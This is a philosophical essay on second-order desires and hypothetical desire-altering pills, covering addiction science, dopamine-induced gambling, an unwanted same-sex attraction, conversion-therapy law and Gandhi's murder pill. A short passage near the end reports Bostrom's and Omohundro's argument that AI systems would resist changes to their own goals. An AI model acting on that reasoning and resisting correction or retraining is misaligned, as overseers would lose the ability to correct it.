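Robinson and Berridge point out that people often relapse months or years after detoxification. People also become addicted to nicotine, which is not strongly pleasurable, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. The usual explanation for much of the twentieth century, that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal, does not fully account for these cases. If it did, Mimi's craving would be a fairly sensible response to the prospect of feeling ill, and it would end when her withdrawal did.

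Their own theory began with unexpected results. Like most researchers in the 1980s, they believed that dopamine caused pleasure, but rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still licked their lips at sweet tastes. Drugs that only blocked dopamine did not reduce the licking either.

The licking still seemed to be a sign of enjoyment, not only a reflex. When the researchers trained the dopamine-depleted rats to dislike a sweet taste, the rats began to gape at it, as rats and human infants do at bitter tastes. A drug that made food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their positive reactions to another sweet taste. Their enjoyment of food could apparently still rise or fall, but they had lost the motivation to get it.

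Robinson and Berridge's 1993 theory combines this result with two findings about drugs. In vulnerable people, repeated doses with breaks between them make the dopamine system react more strongly, which researchers call sensitisation. This change can last for years after the person stops taking the drug. If dopamine produces wanting rather than liking, such a person will increasingly want the drug without necessarily liking it more.

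The sensitised system produces wanting in bursts rather than all the time. These bursts occur when the person comes across something she associates with the drug or vividly imagines taking it, and stress can make them stronger. Flight attendants who smoke typically have no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, but begin to crave a cigarette towards the end.

"Wanting" has a narrower meaning in this theory than in everyday speech. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts it with ordinary desire, which has a goal the person could state, such as being off heroin by Christmas. "Wanting" is an urge that depends more on cues and on the state of the dopamine system at the time. When Mimi passes the house where she used to buy heroin, she can feel that urge and still desire to quit.

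According to the theory, addicts can still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. So Mimi may still enjoy heroin, but the strength of her craving is no longer a good measure of how much she enjoys it.

Researchers have separated wanting from liking much further in rats. They stimulated the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever a rat met a metal rod that gave it mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two encounters. The stimulated rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the stimulation does not make shocks pleasant. Robinson and Berridge suggest only that a few extreme human addictions might be like this.

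Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, and other researchers dispute parts of it. George Koob and his colleagues still think addicts take drugs mainly to escape distress, while others emphasise habit or weakened self-control. Some researchers also doubt that opioids such as heroin work through dopamine, which would matter for Mimi in particular. Robinson and Berridge answer that opioids raise dopamine indirectly, by suppressing cells that normally restrain it, and that cues associated with heroin set off strong reactions in the relevant parts of users' brains. Sensitisation affects some people more than others, and only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. The separation of wanting and liking seems better established than the claim that it is the main cause of addiction.

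Real addicts also differ from Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who never manages to resist. Most can resist at times, and they respond to threats and rewards. This doesn't necessarily mean they simply prefer the drug. Commenters on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* discussed a similar argument of Caplan's, that people who wash their hands compulsively may just like washing, since they could stop if someone held a gun to their head. One commenter replied that a person with a broken foot could also climb the stairs at gunpoint.

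Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to starvation. A starving man may refuse food several times, but he thinks and dreams about it constantly, and few people could refuse it every time. Mimi will likewise have to resist her craving again and again for as long as she has it, and giving in once may be enough to cause a relapse. This supports the unstated assumption in the argument for the pill that if a desire is bad, there is reason to remove it as well as to avoid acting on it.

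### Medicines that create an urge to gamble

Because Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions, according to Robinson and Berridge. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* describes people with the disease as generally industrious, cautious and uninterested in novelty. But some patients who take dopamine agonists begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Doctors first linked the gambling to dopamine treatment in 2000.

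Between 1.7 and 6.1% of people with Parkinson's disease gamble pathologically, compared with a lifetime rate of about 0.9 to 2.5% in the general public. These figures do not separate patients by drug. The DOMINION study of 3,090 patients, which *Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* treats as the main source on how common such problems are, found compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour in 17.1% of those who took a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of those who did not. Most of the second group took levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, so 6.9% is not the rate in untreated patients.

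The study did not assign patients to drugs at random. Doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, and people who develop the disease young are more prone to gambling problems anyway, so some of the difference may not be due to the drug. Estimates vary widely. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reports rates of such disorders from 2.6 to 34.8% among people with Parkinson's disease, and Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on agonists may feel strong new urges. Part of the variation probably comes from what researchers count, since a strong urge does not always amount to a disorder.

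Some patients come to crave levodopa and visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Robinson and Berridge report that these patients want the medicine more than other patients do but do not necessarily like it more.

Suppose a retired accountant who never cared for betting starts taking an agonist, and a few months later he is losing his savings on slot machines. Unlike a desire-removing pill, the agonist has given him a new desire. If he is appalled by the urge, Frankfurt and Watson can both explain why it isn't really his own. But patients with such urges very often develop hypomania as well, a state of unusually high mood and energy. The accountant may be delighted with his new life and see no reason to change it. By Frankfurt's test he would be a willing gambler, and it might be hard to find the cool moment that Watson's test requires.

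The accountant's family could reasonably suspect that the drug had changed his judgement along with his desires. But their objection can't rest only on the fact that a medicine caused the change. If an antidepressant restored a woman's desire to see her friends, hardly anyone would tell her that she didn't really want to see them. Her desire fits with what she cared about before she became depressed, whereas the accountant's urge to gamble conflicts with what he has cared about for decades, and he has learned nothing new about gambling that would justify it.

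### How far to trust a strong desire

If a drug can make a desire stronger without making its object more enjoyable or worthwhile, the strength of a desire is a poor guide to what is good for a person. This is a problem for the simple desire-satisfaction theory, which weights desires by their strength. Suppose Mimi's craving for heroin has strength 10, and taking it would frustrate her desires to stay healthy (strength 4), keep her job (5) and look after her children (6). Taking it scores 10 − 15 = −5 and abstaining scores 15 − 10 = 5, so on this theory she should abstain.

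Now suppose that sensitisation doubles the strength of the craving. Taking heroin scores 20 − 15 = 5, and abstaining scores 15 − 20 = −5. The theory implies that heroin has become the better choice, which is hard to believe because Mimi likes it no more than before and cares just as much about her children.

Heathwood's distinction between wanting something in the behavioural sense and finding it genuinely attractive may not solve the problem, because a craving makes its object seem attractive, while Mimi may have to force herself to abstain. A desire theorist could ask which whole life she would prefer, and she would presumably choose the one without heroin. But the pill is a good choice even on the simple theory. With the craving gone, she can satisfy her other desires without frustrating it. That outcome scores 15 however strong the craving had become. This argument does not depend on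 Frankfurt's claim that she has disowned the craving.

Strong desires usually deserve more trust than Mimi's craving, because people mostly want things that they like or value. A mother's wish for her sick child to recover may be overwhelming, but that is no reason to distrust it. A desire is more doubtful when particular cues set it off, it keeps growing although its object is no more rewarding, and the person who has it thinks it foolish whenever she is calm. Mimi's craving has all of these features. A second-order desire to be rid of another desire could be mistaken, as in the case of the man who wishes he were not attracted to men, but nothing suggests that Mimi's is.

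A real medicine would be riskier than the imagined pill. Dopamine also helps people to want food, company and work, so a drug that ended Mimi's craving by suppressing dopamine in general might leave her with little desire to see her children. Trials of semaglutide for alcohol craving are one test of whether a medicine can be more selective.

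## The man who wishes he were not attracted to men

Larry, a character invented by the blogger Alicorn, grew up believing that homosexuality is disgusting and wrong. He is attracted to his neighbor Ted, but the attraction repels him and he desperately wants to be rid of it. Alicorn compares him with Mimi, another invented character, because people tend to judge the two differently. Most readers think the real Mimi is the one who wants to be free of heroin, but they see Larry as a gay man whose upbringing left him with a wish that isn't really his.

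Yet the two cases have the same structure, because Larry and Mimi each still have a first-order desire that they want not to have. If Larry also tries not to act on his attraction and fails, he fits Frankfurt's description of the unwilling addict as closely as Mimi does. Frankfurt's theory then implies that his attraction is less truly his own than his wish to resist it. Both desires also count as bad under premise 2 of the argument for the pill, which says that a desire is bad if its owner rejects it.

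Heroin is ruining Mimi's life, while Larry's attraction harms him only through the distress he feels about it. That gives Mimi an extra reason to take the pill, but it doesn't explain why so many readers would discount Larry's rejection of his attraction altogether. They might think his wish rests on a false moral belief, or that it is foreign to him because it came from his upbringing. Or they might just be siding with the part of Larry they approve of.

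### A wish that rests on a false belief

Perhaps Larry most wants to live decently, and he thinks a decent man would not be attracted to men. His wish to change would then rest on a mistake, like Fred's request for the box that did not hold the diamond. If Larry came to believe that there is nothing wrong with loving a man, he would no longer wish to change, and the conflict would end even though he was attracted to the same people as before. Mimi has no such mistake to correct, because she is right that heroin is keeping her from looking after her children.

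A version of the test for the man who refused sushi can show whether this describes Larry. Suppose a priest he trusts persuades him that God does not object to homosexuality. If Larry is relieved and stops wanting to change, his wish depended on the belief that God objects. But he may still recoil at the thought of touching Ted, since disgust learned in childhood can outlast the opinion that came with it. He would then have two first-order reactions to Ted, attraction and disgust, and might come to want a pill that removes the disgust instead of the attraction.

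Fred can test his belief by opening the box, but it is harder to say who decides that Larry's is false. Larry can test some of what he believes in a similar way. If he thinks that gay relationships never last, he can meet gay couples. But his belief may also depend on God's existence or on a particular reading of scripture, which well-informed people dispute. It may ultimately rest on a purely moral conviction that sex between men is wrong whatever its consequences. A reader who shares that conviction will think that Larry, like Mimi, correctly sees that a desire is drawing him towards something bad. Asking what Larry would want with full knowledge doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what he would then know.

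There are good reasons to think the belief is false. Relationships between men bring the partners affection, pleasure and support, as other relationships do, and it is hard to name anyone they harm. But these are moral arguments about homosexuality. They don't come from the structure of Larry's desires, so someone who looked only at that structure could not tell him apart from Mimi.

### A wish that came from his upbringing

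Larry would probably never have wanted to change if the adults around him had not taught him that homosexuality was wrong. So the wish seems to have come from other people, while the attraction seems to have come from within him.

But Mimi also learned from other people that parents should look after their children. A gay man who is content to be gay may have learned his contentment from tolerant parents. If an upbringing is enough to make an attitude foreign, his contentment is as foreign as Larry's shame. An outside cause doesn't settle whether an attitude is a person's own, just as it didn't for the woman whose antidepressant restored her desire to see her friends.

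The philosopher Joshua Knobe has written about a real man in a similar position, Mark Pierpont, a devotee of the "ex-gay" movement who disapproved of his own attraction to men. *The True Self* (2011), a post about the case on the blog The Dish, includes a reply by the writer Noah Millman. Millman would bet that Pierpont sees his real self as the one in conflict. He says that Pierpont's desires come from Pierpont himself and not from the devil, and that the repression also comes from him and not from society.

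Millman is guessing about another man's point of view, but he notices that the appeal to upbringing overlooks how much of Larry's life his faith may shape, including how he treats his friends, how he spends his Sundays and how he mourned his grandmother. Anyone who dismissed all of that faith as foreign to him would also be dismissing much of who he is.

How the adults taught Larry may matter more than the fact that they did. If they punished him for asking questions and made sure he never met a happy gay couple, he had little chance to find out whether they were right. That gives him reason to distrust the belief, but it doesn't prove the belief false, since parents also shout at children to teach them not to run into the road. So his upbringing matters mainly as evidence about whether his belief is mistaken.

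### The self that observers approve of

The remaining explanation is that readers may be treating the side of Larry they approve of as his real self. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether people do this, and in the experiment closest to Larry's case they described a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues report in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* that liberals were more likely to say that the desire belonged to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to say this of the belief. Both groups were judging the same man, so the structure of his desires can't explain why they disagreed.

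In another experiment, 130 people read short descriptions of characters who had changed. One character, for example, went from mistreating ethnic minorities to treating them with respect, or the reverse. Participants chose whether the change came from the character's true self, his surface self, or neither. The researchers defined the true self as the deepest and most essential aspect of his being, and the surface self as what he had learned from others. Participants chose the true self more often when the character had changed for the better. Another 201 people judged more political changes, and their own politics had a small effect on their answers.

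Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated these last two experiments with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four good changes and four bad ones, and on average attributed 2.72 of the good changes and 2.14 of the bad ones to the true self. Participants also rated, from 1 to 9, how far each character was now being true to the deepest part of himself, with averages of 6.81 after good changes and 5.23 after bad ones.

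In the political experiment, the conservative changes included a gay person becoming heterosexual and an atheist becoming religious. The liberal changes included a sexist coming to treat women as equals. Participants rated to what extent each change came from something that had always been deep within the person.

| Participants | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
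|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

This political effect was much larger than in the original experiment. Some of the changes were not very political, which may have narrowed the gap on the liberal side. For example, a greedy person becoming generous counted as a liberal change, but few conservatives favour greed. Lee and Feldman did not repeat the experiment about the man in conflict, so there is less evidence about cases like Larry's than for the general pattern.

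Things other than approval also affect these judgements. Participants traced just over half of the bad changes to the true self, but an average of only 1.46 out of four neutral changes, such as coming to prefer a different kind of computer. They may assume that any moral change, welcome or not, is more likely to come from the true self than a change of taste is.

Even misanthropic people show this pattern. De Freitas and colleagues measured how misanthropic 280 Americans were and asked some of them whether characters who had changed would go back to their old ways. The more misanthropic participants were readier to predict that reformed characters would relapse. But among those who answered the question about the true self, even the most misanthropic gave an average of 5.92 to changes for the better and 4.10 to changes for the worse. A second study found the same preference for good changes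 in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. The researchers recruited the participants outside the United States through universities and excluded 161 of the study's 712 people for failing an attention check, so the study is weaker evidence about whole populations than the list of countries suggests.

Approval seems to affect judgements about self-control as well. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) includes weakness of will among the judgements that beliefs about the true self influence. In one example from this research, John, a professional assassin, decides after much thought that he should carry on killing. The next day, the feeling that it is wrong sways him, and he looks for other work. People are less inclined to call him weak-willed than if he had decided to quit and then killed someone for the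 money, although he goes against his own decision in both versions. Similarly, readers who approve of gay relationships might hesitate to call Larry weak if he resolved to avoid Ted and then kissed him, but they would probably not hesitate to call Mimi weak if she resolved to avoid her dealer and then rang him.

### Desires that nobody approves or disapproves of

If approval has this much influence, heroin is a poor example for showing that a person's rejection of a desire matters. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, gives two versions of a story about a woman called Sandra. In the usual version, she craves heroin and wishes she didn't. In the reversed version, the thought of heroin revolts her, but her friends all use it, and she wishes she could lose the aversion and fit in. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, yet hardly anyone would say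 that the aversion is not really hers. Knobe concludes that readers of the usual version were reacting to the heroin and not to her wish.

A fair test therefore needs desires that observers find neither good nor bad. Knobe imagines a student, Sandra, who is strongly drawn to subject A but always concludes on reflection that she ought to study subject B. She stays up at night reading about A, thinks this is a big mistake, and wants to stop wanting to study it. According to Knobe, most people see her pull towards A as more authentic than her conclusion that she ought to study B, which is the opposite of what Frankfurt's theory predicts.

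Knobe gives no figures for this case, and its details may lead people to favour A. Someone who reads about a subject late into the night presumably enjoys it, and since we aren't told why she chose B, we may suspect that her parents chose it for her. Suppose instead that she opens the books on A out of habit and gets bored within minutes, while an hour of B always leaves her wanting to know more. Many people might then side with her considered view. So the example may show that people trust a desire when its object suits the person who has it, rather than that they trust desires more when their owners reject them.

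This weakens the popular argument that Larry should keep his attraction because it is part of his true self. Someone who makes this argument has probably decided what his true self is partly by deciding which side of him is good. A conservative counsellor could use the same argument to recommend the opposite. People who side with Larry's attraction may still be right to approve of it, but it would be more honest for both sides to argue about what is good for Larry without appealing to his true self.

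Frankfurt could fairly reply that he was explaining what makes a desire a person's own, not predicting how people would answer a survey. But much of his theory's appeal comes from the feeling that an unwilling addict's craving isn't really his own, and the experiments suggest another source for that feeling.

### Huckleberry Finn

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's novel Huckleberry Finn to argue that a person's considered judgement can be less trustworthy than the desire it conflicts with. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, but he has absorbed the morality of the slave-owning society he grew up in, so he believes he is stealing from Jim's owner, a woman who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in. But when he meets men hunting for runaway slaves, he can't bring himself to do it. He lies to protect Jim and afterwards thinks badly of himself for it.

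Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit. On her reading, he has come to see Jim during their journey as a person much like himself, with hopes and worries of his own, and this, rather than mere squeamishness or soft-heartedness, stops him from betraying Jim. Huck never concludes that slavery is wrong, and the principles he would state if asked are badly mistaken, but he responds to a good reason without recognising it as one. The case is awkward for both Watson and Frankfurt, because in a calm and honest moment Huck would have said that returning Jim was the right thing to do.

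Larry may be in a similar position. If he notices how kind Ted is and looks forward to their conversations, his feelings may be responding to things that would make a life with Ted good, even though he believes such a life would be shameful. The comparison is weaker if he feels only physical attraction, because people can be attracted to someone they know is cruel. The comparison also depends on a moral judgement. Huck's story is persuasive because readers already know that slavery is wrong. If a police officer believes he must arrest his violent brother and finds he can't, few people would say that his feelings were a better guide than his principles.

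Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed a way to compare the two sides of a conflict without first deciding which is good. They suggested that people deserve more praise or blame for an action when the attitudes behind it are well integrated, meaning deep and not in conflict with other deep attitudes. Mimi's craving is strong, but it clashes with nearly everything else she cares about. Huck's concern for Jim probably fits the rest of his character better than the property rules he picked up from adults do.

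The answer for Larry depends on details missing from the original story. If he is a romantic man who took his beliefs about homosexuality from his parents and has hardly thought about them since, his attraction is better integrated than his wish to lose it. If he is devout and has built his friendships and working life around his church, he may have two deep attitudes that oppose each other. In that case, neither might be better integrated than the other, which would bring us back to Millman's view that the real man is the one in conflict.

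### What the pill would do

The pill would remove Larry's attraction to men but would not make him attracted to women, so he might have no sexual desire for anyone. If he hoped for a conventional marriage, he would need a second pill to make him attracted to women. He would also still believe that homosexuality is wrong, and he might still be ashamed of having been attracted to men.

People often object that conversion therapy, the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation, doesn't work and does harm. Neither objection would apply to a safe and effective pill. In 2014, the ethicists Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu considered whether research into the biology of love and attraction might one day make "high-tech" conversion therapy possible, and they called for legal and procedural safeguards to protect vulnerable children from it. The case for protecting children is strong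 even if the pill is perfectly safe. Larry would take it because he rejects his own desire, but a child whose parents want to give it to him may have no view about his desires.

Adults are a harder case. In 2013 the same three ethicists, with Olga Wudarczyk, proposed conditions for using drugs to end a dangerous love, such as a woman's attachment to a husband who beats her. Roughly, the love must be clearly harmful, she must freely want the drug, the drug must help her follow her higher-order goals over her lower-order feelings, and she might be unable to overcome those feelings without it. Larry might meet all the conditions except clear harm. His attraction is harmful only if his belief about homosexuality is true, or if other people will make him suffer for it.

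Another man sees nothing wrong with being gay, but he lives in a country that imprisons gay men, and he can't leave. The pill might keep him out of prison, so he has a strong prudential reason to take it. His desire conflicts with his other aims only because of what the authorities would do to him. If he moved to a country where nobody minded, he would no longer want the pill. He wants to be safe, and a visa would be a much better remedy. If many men in his position took the pill, fewer would be left to demand a change in the law, and the police might find it easier to blame those who had refused. Even so, it would be hard to criticise a frightened man for taking it.

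Outside pressure can come from a lack of partners as well as from hostility. A gay man in a small, friendly town might want to be attracted to women because he can't find a boyfriend there. His reason is like that of the person who is better off liking mashed potatoes because he will never afford fine dinners. But he only needs to add an attraction to women, since losing his attraction to men would not help him.

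Suppose a man is attracted mainly to men but is happily married to a woman. He wants to lose his attraction to men because it distracts him from the life he has chosen. He doesn't think homosexuality is wrong, and nobody is pressuring him. He would still want this in the most tolerant country in the world, and his wish does not depend on any obvious mistake. His case is more like Mimi's than Larry's is, because his attraction gets in the way of something else he values. Anyone who wanted to deny him a safe pill would have to explain why he should not make this decision about his own mind.

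### Existing treatments and the law

The treatments people can seek are much worse than the imagined pill. Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy with minors in 2019, citing evidence that links it to depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. The link alone does not show how much of the harm comes from the therapy and how much from a hostile family. About half of US states have laws against the practice, according to *Supreme Court Endorses Abusive Anti-LGBTQ+ Treatment for Minors* (2026), by the campaign group Alliance for Justice.

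Those laws are now in doubt. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Colorado's ban discriminates by viewpoint when the state applies it to a counsellor who only talks to her clients. The lower courts must now reconsider the case under strict scrutiny, a very demanding constitutional test. SCOTUSblog reports that the Court strongly hinted that the ban would fail it.

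The counsellor, Kaley Chiles, says she helps clients reach their own goals, and that some hope to reduce unwanted attractions. Her argument relies on second-order desires, much as the argument for giving Larry the pill does. It is least convincing for a minor who still depends on parents who disapprove of homosexuality, since he may have that goal because of them. The ruling would probably not protect a pill, because it concerns speech. CHLPI's *This is Not Medical Advice* (2026) contrasts the ruling with the Court's decision the previous summer to uphold Tennessee's ban on gender-affirming care for minors, which strengthened the states' power to regulate medical treatment.

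### What Larry could do first

Larry can examine his belief now and take the pill later. If he takes the pill first, he will lose much of his motive for examining the belief. And if he discovers years later that it was false, he will have given up the chance of loving someone like Ted for no good reason. A devout Larry might answer that waiting is also dangerous, because he could give in to the attraction and commit what he regards as a serious sin. But if he can usually keep his resolutions, a year spent reading and talking to gay people who share his faith would be a small sacrifice compared with a permanent change.

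If he still holds his belief after that year and still wants the pill, the case for refusing him would be much weaker, although those who think the belief false would still expect him to lose something valuable. He would probably be content afterwards, because the attraction that had troubled him would be gone. But he would probably be content whether or not his belief was true, so his contentment would be poor evidence that he had chosen well.

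## Gandhi and the pill that would make him want to kill

If Larry's later contentment can't show whether he should take his pill, an alternative is to judge the change by what he wants beforehand. Yudkowsky usually illustrates this with a story about Gandhi, imagined as a perfect pacifist. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to be killed and knows that he would kill some if he took it.

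Telling Gandhi that he would enjoy the murders after taking the pill would not persuade him to take it. Believing this would only make the pill more repellent to him.

### Judging a change by the desires one has now

Gandhi judges the pill as he would any other choice, by asking what would happen if he took it and how good or bad that would be according to his current desires. His future desire to kill matters to him only because it would lead to murders.

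This reasoning sometimes allows a person to change their desires. erratio (2010), in *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, asks whether it would be right to force the pill on Gandhi if a serial killer were hiding under his bed. Or suppose that Gandhi could prevent a massacre only by becoming a man who would murder two people. His present desires favour taking the pill if he wants as few people as possible to be killed, but not if he wants above all never to kill anyone himself.

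Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the general argument for protecting one's desires. An agent is more likely to achieve its current aims if it still has them next year, because it will still be working towards them. The argument covers only things the agent wants for their own sake. If Fred wants box A only because he thinks it contains the diamond, he should stop wanting it as soon as he learns that the diamond is in box B.

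Yudkowsky used this reasoning to argue that an AI able to rewrite its own program would not necessarily want to rewrite its goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, and Bostrom extended the argument to advanced AI systems in general. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It would resist a change that made it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

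### When a smoker should take the pill

Gandhi's pill would add a desire, but the same rule applies to a pill that removes one. Simple arithmetic shows when such a pill is worth taking. Suppose Ruth's desire to smoke has weight D, and not smoking would satisfy her desires for good health and savings, which have a combined weight of 7. An unsatisfied desire counts as zero rather than as a loss, so that any discomfort from living with a craving can be counted separately. If Ruth takes the pill, she loses the desire to smoke and stops smoking.

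If D is 9 and Ruth acts on the total, she smokes, because 9 is more than 7. She refuses the pill because, by her present desires, taking it would lead to an outcome worth only 7. If D is 4, she abstains and gets 7, so she gains nothing from the pill, which would also give her 7.

So a pill that removes desires is useless to someone who always acts on the combined weight of her desires and can ignore the outweighed ones without difficulty. If she wants something enough, she will want to keep wanting it, and otherwise she already goes without it. For example, Nora prefers tea to coffee and can simply drink tea, so she has no reason to get rid of her desire for coffee.

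Real smokers can't ignore their cravings so easily. Suppose that resisting takes 2 away from Ruth's total, through discomfort and lost concentration. If D is 4, abstaining without the pill gives her 7 − 2 = 5, and the pill gives her 7. If D is 6, she smokes, because 6 is more than 5. This isn't foolish, since smoking is the better of her two options without the pill, but she would still do better with it.

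Ruth's craving can also be stronger than the value she places on smoking, as Robinson and Berridge's work on addiction suggests. Suppose she gives smoking a weight of only 4, but the craving influences her behaviour with a strength of 8. She smokes and gets 4, although abstaining would have given her 5. The pill would give her 7, a gain of 3.

| Weight of smoking (D) | Cost of resisting | Smoking | Abstaining | Pill | What Ruth does without the pill | Gain from the pill |
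|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 7 | Smokes | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | Abstains | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Abstains | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 | Smokes | 1 |
| 4, but with a pull of 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Smokes | 3 |

Ruth's present desires therefore give her a reason to take a pill only if resisting the craving is a burden to her, or if its pull is stronger than the value she places on smoking. A conflict between the desire and her other aims is not enough.

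The last row assumes that a person's values and the pull on her behaviour can differ. Some economists would dispute this, since they often treat temptation as a brief change in preferences. On this view, someone offered a box of chocolates briefly prefers pleasure to health, then switches back and regrets it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this leaves out the feeling of being torn. If his preferences had switched, he would eat the chocolate without inner struggle. He suggests that his values stay the same and that something else, such as a visceral urge, interferes with how they normally guide his actions. He compares this to an anxious traveller who knows that a plane crash is extremely unlikely but makes a long journey by land anyway.

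The disagreement affects when Ruth would want the pill. On the economists' view, D might be 4 at breakfast and rise to 9 when a craving comes at eleven, so she would accept the pill at breakfast and refuse it at eleven. On Pettigrew's view, D could stay at 4 all day, so the pill would be the better choice at both times, though the craving might stop her from taking it at eleven.

### Whether a desire should count in the decision to remove it

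In these sums, Ruth's desire to smoke counts even in judging a life in which she no longer has it, which follows from Gandhi's rule. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on changes of desire and well-being, explains that a person following the rule must use a desire, along with all her others, to rank the situations in which she has lost it.

If D is 9, the decision depends on whether D counts. If it does, smoking beats the pill by 9 to 7. If it doesn't, smoking satisfies none of the desires that count, so the pill wins by 7 to 0. If D is 4, the pill is at least as good as her other options either way.

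Mimi's case implicitly raised the same question. Her life with the pill scored 15 because she would no longer have a craving to frustrate. That is a reasonable way to measure how well her life would then go, but it doesn't count her present craving. If we do count that craving, which has a strength of 20, her life with the pill scores −5, the same as abstaining without it. Taking heroin scores higher, so on this count Mimi should refuse the pill.

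A remark by Parfit, which Pettigrew quotes, suggests how to decide which desires should count. When Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and this desire was "not conditional on its own persistence", meaning that he wanted to be a poet even if he would later stop wanting to be one. By contrast, a thirsty man usually wants water because he is thirsty, and if his thirst vanished harmlessly, he would not feel that he had missed out by not drinking.

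Ruth's desire to smoke may be like thirst. If she wants cigarettes only for as long as she craves them, her desire gives her no reason to object to losing it, and she can leave it out of the sum even if D is 9. But she may love the cigarette she has with her oldest friend on the balcony and want many more such evenings. In that case, losing the desire would also mean losing something she cares about, so the desire should count.

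Gandhi's desire is not conditional in this way. He wants people to stay alive whether or not he will care about them later. If no desire ever counted in the decision to remove it, he would have to judge the murder pill without considering his concern for other people's lives. He might still refuse it to stay out of prison, but a large enough bribe could change his mind.

Ignoring every desire that its owner rejects would also be too simple. That rule would work in Mimi's case, but it would ignore Larry's attraction to Ted even if he rejected it because of a false belief.

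### The contented murderer

A man who enjoys killing people and has no wish to stop would refuse a pill that made him care about others, for the same reason that Gandhi refused his. He knows he would kill fewer people if he took it, which is a loss by his present desires.

The rule therefore can't explain why Gandhi is right to refuse and the murderer is wrong. By following it, each of them would serve the desires he already has, good or bad. Gandhi's refusal is admirable because the people he would have killed matter, and they would matter even if he didn't care about them.

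Sometimes the murderer could accept the cure without abandoning the rule. Omohundro notes that an agent may agree to a change in its goals if the alternative is even worse by its present goals, and gives the example of criminals who agree to be rehabilitated. A murderer who faces execution might take the pill to live, and real offenders who are offered drugs that suppress sexual desire can face a less extreme version of that choice. But a murderer who expects never to be caught has no reason under the rule to change.

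The problem also affects people who harm nobody. erratio describes Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless and will never improve. A pill would cure him permanently, without side effects, but he refuses it because he doesn't want his future self to live under the delusion that everything is fine. Most people would want Charlie to take his pill and Gandhi to refuse his, although both men are protecting what they now care about.

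One difference is that Charlie's refusal depends on a belief about his future, which may be false and which his depression may have caused. He might also have other desires that give him reason to take the pill. Alicorn, commenting on the post, suggests he may care about his family, whom his depression harms. If so, someone could persuade him to take the pill by appealing to that desire. But if he has no such desire and nobody can change his belief, under the rule he should stay depressed.

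The rule also seems to imply that growing up is bad. *The Desire Machine* observes that people are less likely to bring something about once they stop wanting it, so present desires will tend to count against almost any change in them. A six-year-old girl may want to spend her life looking after ponies. Judged by that desire, becoming a woman who prefers chemistry would be a mistake, and she should prevent it if she can.

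Bostrom acknowledges that people often let their deepest aims change, or even choose to change them. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it in a way she can't yet imagine. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less. He can spend more time with his friend Gail, who has a better sense of fun, and expect to pick up some of it. The rule allows both changes because a present desire favours each of them, but it doesn't allow such a change for the girl who wants ponies, because she has no wish to be different.

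People may also want incompatible things. In Greg Egan's story "Axiomatic", which readers of erratio's post discuss, a robber has shot a pacifist's partner. The pacifist wants to kill the robber but can't bring himself to, so he buys a temporary change to his mind that makes him think human lives don't matter. He shoots the robber, and at the end of the story he plans to make the change permanent. Unlike Gandhi, he already wanted to kill someone before the change. By the time he considers making it permanent, he also knows what it is like not to care.

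### A million dollars a pill

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), by Scott Alexander, tells a version of the Gandhi story in which he changes in small steps. Gandhi would refuse the original murder pill even for $1 million. But suppose someone offers him $1 million to take a weaker pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by 1%. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives if he gave it to charity. So Gandhi accepts, and he gets the same offer again.

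Gandhi might decide at the start that five pills would be acceptable but six would not, because 95% is the lowest level at which he can be sure of living by his ideals. But after taking five, he decides about the sixth with only 95% of his original reluctance to kill. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but he thinks 90% would be safe enough. At 90% he is comfortable with 85%, and he continues until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

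Gandhi judges each pill by the desires he has when it is offered, and each one seems worth taking. Yet the whole series would have horrified the original Gandhi. So before he takes the first pill, he should ask how the man he becomes will respond to the next offer. If he can't stop that man from continuing, his choice is between no pills and all of them, and he should turn down the first million.

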